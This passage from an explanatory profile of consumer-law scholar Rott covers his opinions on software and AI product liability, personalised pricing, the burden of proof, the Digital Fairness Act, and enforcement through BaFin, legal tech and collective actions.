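Rott supported compulsory insurance, pointing to PIP's insolvency. The cap on liability, which Germany pressed for in the 1980s, had apparently never been reached.

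The third row matters most for victims. Under the 2024 directive, a court must presume a defect, causation or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. This comes close to Rott's second choice. A defendant may also have to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But this duty covers only evidence the defendant has, and the directive contains no general duty to create logs. A company that recorded nothing may therefore have nothing to disclose, which is the gap Rott wanted to close.

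The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is nearly the position Rott took in 2018. The directive keeps the development-risk defence, but the manufacturer must now show that the defect could not have been discovered at any time while it controlled the product.

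These similarities do not show that Rott influenced the directive. The Commission was already asking about software before he wrote, and he presented several of his points as the prevailing view among lawyers. He cited Fritz-Ulli Pieper in support of his approach to self-learning systems. Rott returned to the subject in a 2020 book chapter on product liability in the age of digitalisation, two years before the Commission proposed the new directive.

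### The German reform and its critics

In October 2018, a few months after Rott's opinion, a working group of German justice ministries saw no need for legislation as long as courts could handle digital cases under existing rules. In its report, published by Justiz NRW (2019), the group also warned against separate regimes for digital and non-digital cases. Rott agreed that judges could resolve many of the questions by interpretation, but objected that this would take years and that consumers rarely sue when the law is uncertain. His special burden of proof for software is the kind of separate rule the working group wanted to avoid.

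The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the directive, reached parliament in February 2026. It is the first comprehensive reform of the field since 1989 and, as Wagner told the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, replaces the existing Product Liability Act. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce and industry, objected that the rules on proof went further than the directive required and would cause disproportionate bureaucracy. Rott's proposed logging duty would have added to that burden. He had argued in 2018 that the technical means, such as log files, already existed, and that keeping records protects a maker's position in court.

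The Bundestag scheduled its final vote on the new product liability act for 8 October 2026, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The governing coalition announced that week that the act had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules apply from 9 December 2026 and cover apps, other software and AI systems, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

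The German reform covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which have a ten-year time limit. Courts may therefore still have to decide until late 2036 whether a program sold before the reform was a "movable" thing, and Rott's arguments about brakes and kidneys could still matter.

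## What has he advised consumer organisations and public bodies?

The consumer organisation vzbv has asked Rott for opinions on product liability and other subjects. Since 2018 he has written or co-written about ten studies for vzbv and BEUC, most of them on digital markets or enforcement. He has also contributed to nearly as many for ministries and EU institutions.

### How a commissioned opinion works

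The client chooses the subject, pays for the work and usually publishes the result. The opinion on debt collection is typical. In October 2025, the University of Oldenburg announced that vzbv had commissioned Rott to write it, with a focus on collection costs and on creditors that use a collection firm from their own corporate group. He presented the opinion to a small invited audience on 23 April 2026.

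The client then uses the opinion to argue for new law. BEUC launched the project behind *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024) as a "research and advocacy initiative", with support from the Adessium Foundation. Business groups also use studies for advocacy. European retail associations, for example, rely on a study of online retail by Kühling and Sauerborn (2024), which reached much more cautious conclusions about the need for reform.

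Clients can also pick an author whose views they already know. The University of Oldenburg lists a 2015 article in which Rott asked whether personalised marketing had made the "average consumer" obsolete as a legal standard. He wrote about legal tech firms in 2018 and published proposals on BaFin in 2019, years before vzbv commissioned opinions on either. He was therefore interested in these subjects before he was paid to advise on them, but vzbv and BEUC could probably guess the direction of his advice.

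### Prices that depend on the buyer

Rott's work on automated decisions about consumers began in earnest in 2019 with two book chapters. One was "A Consumer Perspective on Algorithms", and the other was about dynamic and personalised prices "between freedom of contract and arbitrariness", in the words of its title.

BEUC took up the subject in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a paper by six authors published in March 2021. It examines "structural asymmetries" in digital markets. An online shop, for example, can study each customer and adjust what she sees, while she sees only her own version of the shop. Rott wrote the part on personalised pricing and personalised commercial practices with Micklitz and Orla Lynskey.

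A personalised price depends on the buyer's own characteristics, such as past purchases or the device used (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2026). Dynamic prices, which airlines and hotels often use, change with demand instead, and everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price.

Suppose two neighbours look up the same washing machine in the same online shop. The first sees a price of 449 euros and the second 399. They cannot tell whether the shop judged the first neighbour to be less sensitive to price or cut the price for everybody between the two visits.

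Rott (2021) wrote in *Personalised pricing in essential markets* that consumers facing personalised prices would have to check prices on several devices, or on other people's. Comparison websites are of limited use because they don't show the personalised price. Over time, people lose their sense of what a product normally costs.

He found little help in existing EU law:

- **Data protection law** requires consent to the collection of data, but people always give it. Lawyers also read the right to learn the logic behind an automated decision narrowly, to protect the trader's business secrets.
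- **The Consumer Rights Directive** obliges traders to disclose that they have personalised a price by automated means. The duty does not apply to passenger transport. Because the directive is a full harmonisation measure, it probably also prevents member states from banning the practice.
- **Unfair commercial practices law** might treat silence about personalisation as a misleading omission. Rott considered this "well arguable" but uncertain.

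The law on the first point has since improved for consumers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that people can demand a real explanation of an automated decision about them, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the interests. But as Rott pointed out, telling a customer that her price is personalised still helps her only if she can find a competitor that does not personalise prices.

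Rott treated essential services as a special case. EU electricity law gives households a right to supply at non-discriminatory prices, so a supplier may treat customers differently only for an objective reason. Rott argued that willingness to pay is not such a reason, and concluded that personalised prices are already unlawful within a universal service of this kind. Freedom of contract permits them elsewhere, but he wanted legislators to prohibit them in essential markets generally to protect competition.

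Rott accepted that some people pay less under personalised pricing, but asked how they would know. He also cited studies in which personalised prices were unpopular even with people who expected to gain. Unpopularity does not prove harm, though, and a ban could raise the price for some poorer customers. His argument from competition is better, since a comparison site cannot put competitive pressure on sellers if the prices it shows aren't the ones people pay.

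It is also unclear how common personalised pricing is. *German study finds no evidence of personalised pricing* (2021), published on Recent Developments in European Consumer Law in the same month as BEUC's report, discussed a study that had looked for the practice and not found it. The study is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because researchers testing a shop from outside have much the same problem as the two neighbours.

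The Dutch consumer authority soon confirmed that the practice existed in Europe when it found that the online marketplace Wish had personalised prices without telling its customers. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Personalised pricing is happening*, this was the first such case exposed by a European consumer authority. Wish stopped personalising its prices in the EU on 25 May 2022 rather than disclose the practice. One case is limited evidence about the market as a whole, but it suggests that merely requiring a company to disclose personalised pricing can deter it from using it.

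Later that year the European Parliament's consumer protection committee received its own study of the subject from Alleweldt, Rott and Strycharz (2022). They distinguished prices for individuals from prices for groups, reviewed the evidence on how often companies use them, identified gaps and uncertainties in EU law, and recommended rules to address them.

### Platforms people can hardly avoid

Rott and Lynskey wrote another part of *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, about a "universal service framework" for powerful online platforms. The model comes from electricity, post and telecommunications, where a supplier may have to serve every household on fair terms because people cannot reasonably live without the service. It would restrict such a platform's freedom to choose its customers and set its terms.

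The EU has not introduced a universal service of this kind. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest app stores, search engines and social networks to offer fair access conditions to business users, but not to consumers. One difficulty with the analogy is that households need electricity, whereas it is less obvious which platforms are indispensable and for how long.

In December 2021 BEUC published *The Regulatory Gap*, which Rott wrote with Micklitz and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam. The EU was then preparing a series of laws on platforms, data and AI. According to the 2024 report *Digital fairness for consumers*, this legislation is largely based on the assumption that existing consumer law can deal with the risks to consumers, and it addresses those risks only occasionally and erratically.

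### Proving what a website did

Rott's chapter on the burden of proof takes up 17 of that report's 278 pages, but the problem it covers affects almost every other rule. For example, even if the law clearly requires the shop to disclose personalised prices, the two neighbours must first prove that the price was personalised, and their screenshots prove only that the prices differed.

Website design raises the same difficulty. An online service might test several versions of its cancellation page and show the most confusing one to subscribers who seem likely to give up. A subscriber sees only that page and does not know that other versions exist or why she received this one, and the company holds the test results.

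In its summary of *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024), BEUC describes a growing knowledge gap between providers of complex AI systems and everyone else. It says enforcement becomes nearly impossible unless the rules on the burden of proof change.

Rott's chapter also deals with the standard of proof, which he had proposed lowering for digital products in his 2018 opinion on liability. A lower standard would do little for the neighbours, because a general price cut is as likely an explanation as personalisation, just as the two systems in the smart home were equally suspect. If the shop bore the burden of proof, it would have to produce its price history, which an honest shop could easily do if it had kept one.

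EU law already contains milder tools. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lets courts and authorities require traders to substantiate their factual claims. This covers a notice saying "only two rooms left", but not a personalised price, which contains no factual claim. EU equality law goes further, because once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none.

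Before Rott's chapter appeared, BEUC (2023) had called for a reversal of the burden of proof because of "digital asymmetry", a concept similar to the one in the 2021 study. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) used the softer word "adjust", and its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked that businesses prove compliance when consumers "signal potential misconduct". The DSA Observatory (2026), which cites the 2021 and 2024 reports, also supported a reversal, arguing that unfair practices may be hidden in a service's architecture.

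The burden on business and the protection of consumers both depend on what counts as a signal. If any complaint is enough, shops would have to justify themselves to customers who are merely annoyed. Requiring something like the neighbours' screenshots first would reduce that burden, but consumers could not then challenge tricks that leave no visible trace.

Rott also worked on manipulative design for other bodies. In 2023, he drafted *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness* with Jull Sørensen and Sein for the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers. The same year, he wrote a short study for a Wuppertal Institute project on designs that make people buy more online. The project also considered sustainability.

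### Where the Digital Fairness Act stands

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the old directive's substance and add rules on matters such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In mid-November the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

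On personalised pricing, the proposal is much narrower than what Rott recommended for essential markets. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. Article 13 would not help the two neighbours unless one of them is a minor or vulnerable.

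The definition of vulnerability therefore matters. The draft includes people in a difficult situation, but only if the circumstance is grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". She points out that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. BEUC wanted the law to treat all consumers as potentially vulnerable online, which would have avoided the need to decide who qualifies.

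The Commission's summary of the new substantive rules does not mention the burden of proof, although it also refers to unspecified "horizontal measures". BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the proposal and does not mention the burden of proof either.

Retailers oppose much of the plan. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported that three trade associations, including EuroCommerce, complained of complex rules and high compliance costs. The associations cite Kühling and Sauerborn's finding that existing law is largely adequate against manipulative design and mainly needs better enforcement. Rott would presumably agree about enforcement, but telling authorities and consumer groups to enforce the existing rules does not solve the problem his chapter addresses if the evidence is on the trader's server.

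He also signed an open letter calling for an ambitious act, according to Changing Markets' *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act*. Helberger, Micklitz and Monika Namysłowska, who had written the 2024 report with him, also signed, as did BEUC.

### Rights that somebody can enforce

Rott's opinions repeatedly start from the view that a right is of little use without a workable way to enforce it. Someone whose bank overcharges her by 30 euros will rarely sue, so the bank can keep the money even when she is clearly entitled to it. His 2023 article "The Balance in Consumer Protection between Substantive Law and Enforcement" is about the relationship between substantive law, which determines what a trader owes its customers, and enforcement, which determines who can make the trader comply and at what cost.

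Rott, who already sat on BaFin's consumer advisory board, argued in a 2023 opinion for vzbv that the authority could fill such gaps and complement the lawsuits of consumer organisations. BaFin can order banks and insurers to end serious, lasting or repeated breaches of consumer protection law. In June 2021, for example, it ordered banks to inform customers about invalid interest clauses in long-term savings contracts, and more than 1,000 banks objected.

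He proposed that the law state more clearly when BaFin may act and what it may order. He also recommended that BaFin have discretion over whether to open a case, cooperate more closely with vzbv, and have its decisions on consumers' private-law rights challenged in the civil courts. Using the civil courts is sensible because these disputes depend on contract terms, which civil judges interpret every day. Discretion has a drawback for consumers because BaFin could decide not to pursue a case. When vzbv published the opinion, it called for more powers for BaFin.

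Rott and Claire Feldhusen wrote another opinion for vzbv in 2024, on clauses that let businesses change their standard terms during a contract.

### Companies that collect debts for consumers, and from them

Rott has proposed separate rules for legal tech companies and for firms that chase consumers for unpaid bills. A passenger whose flight was badly delayed can hand the claim to a legal tech company, which pursues the airline largely by automated means and keeps a share of the compensation. In Germany, such companies often operate under a debt collection licence, and the Legal Services Act governs both them and the firms that collect unpaid bills.

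His opinion on legal tech, which vzbv published in February 2024, covers companies that buy claims, act as brokers or collect debts. He did not want to confine them to debt collection, but in return they would have to inform customers better and accept some control of their prices. He also proposed requiring them to keep customers informed during and after a case, using English law as a model. He treated these companies as a useful means of enforcement that can also harm consumers. Many customers cannot easily judge whether a fee is reasonable, especially if the alternative is to get nothing.

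The 2026 opinion concerns companies that collect debts from consumers. In Germany, a debtor who pays late may have to cover the creditor's collection costs, up to what a lawyer could charge for the same work. Rott proposed ending this link to lawyers' fees for modern mass collection, where software can send thousands of reminders. A separate statute would regulate when companies may charge fees and how much, list prohibited practices, and provide stricter penalties.

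Debt collection within a corporate group is especially contentious because the group can earn money from a customer's late payment. In February 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against vzbv in a test case on this practice, allowing the creditor to claim the costs. Vzbv commissioned Rott's opinion later that year. Creditors can argue that if fees were lower, they would pass the uncovered costs on to customers who pay on time. That is a fair point about the real cost of collection, but it does not justify charging a lawyer's rate for an automated letter.

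Rott had compared practice in Germany and the Baltic states before agreeing to write this opinion. He and Karin Sein ran a project on the subject, which included a conference in Tallinn in September 2024, and published the country reports in 2025.

### Suing for many people at once

Since 2023, EU countries have had to let qualified bodies bring representative actions for redress, such as compensation or refunds. Earlier EU rules only required them to allow actions to stop an unlawful practice. Rott called Germany's version of the new rules "a mixed bag" in the title of a 2024 article.

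BEUC asked him and four colleagues from Germany, Belgium, Italy and Poland to compare the practical obstacles in a study that appeared in March 2025. His co-authors were Axel Halfmeier, Wannes Vandenbussche, Laura Bugatti and Jagna Mucha. They concentrated on three questions:

- **Proof.** A consumer organisation may be able to show that a company broke the law, but still have to prove that each person suffered a loss.
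- **Money.** The organisation bears the cost of the lawsuit, while the compensation goes to the consumers. Outside funders can help, but German law bars an action if the funder is promised more than 10 per cent of the proceeds.
- **Non-financial harm.** People whose data a company has leaked may suffer different degrees of distress, which makes it hard to claim for all of them together.

Outside funding is controversial because investors may pursue profit at the expense of the people they are supposed to help. The European Parliament suspected serious problems, and the Commission ordered a study of litigation funding across the EU. Rott wrote the report on Germany, which, according to the University of Oldenburg, did not confirm the suspicion. At about the same time, he was advising BEUC on how to finance such actions, which is relevant when weighing his findings.

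### Work for public clients

The University of Oldenburg lists the following studies for public clients, together with the projects on its University of Oldenburg research page:

| Year | Client | Subject | Rott's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | German justice ministry | Enforcement by public authorities in Britain, the Netherlands and the US | Author |
| 2018 | GIZ, Germany's development agency | Collective enforcement of consumer claims in Germany | Author |
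| 2020 | European Commission | Product safety | German country report |
| 2021 | European Commission | Product safety | Legal part |
| 2021 | German justice ministry | Creditworthiness checks for home loans | Co-author of the legal part |
| 2022 | European Parliament | Personalised pricing | Co-author |
| 2025 | European Commission | Litigation funding | German country report |
| Ongoing in early 2026 | European Commission | Information hub on representative actions | Team member |

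Rott has advised consumer groups and public clients about equally often, but in different roles. Public clients have often asked him to describe German law or contribute one part of a larger evaluation, usually through a consultancy or research institute, while vzbv and BEUC have mostly asked him how the law should change.
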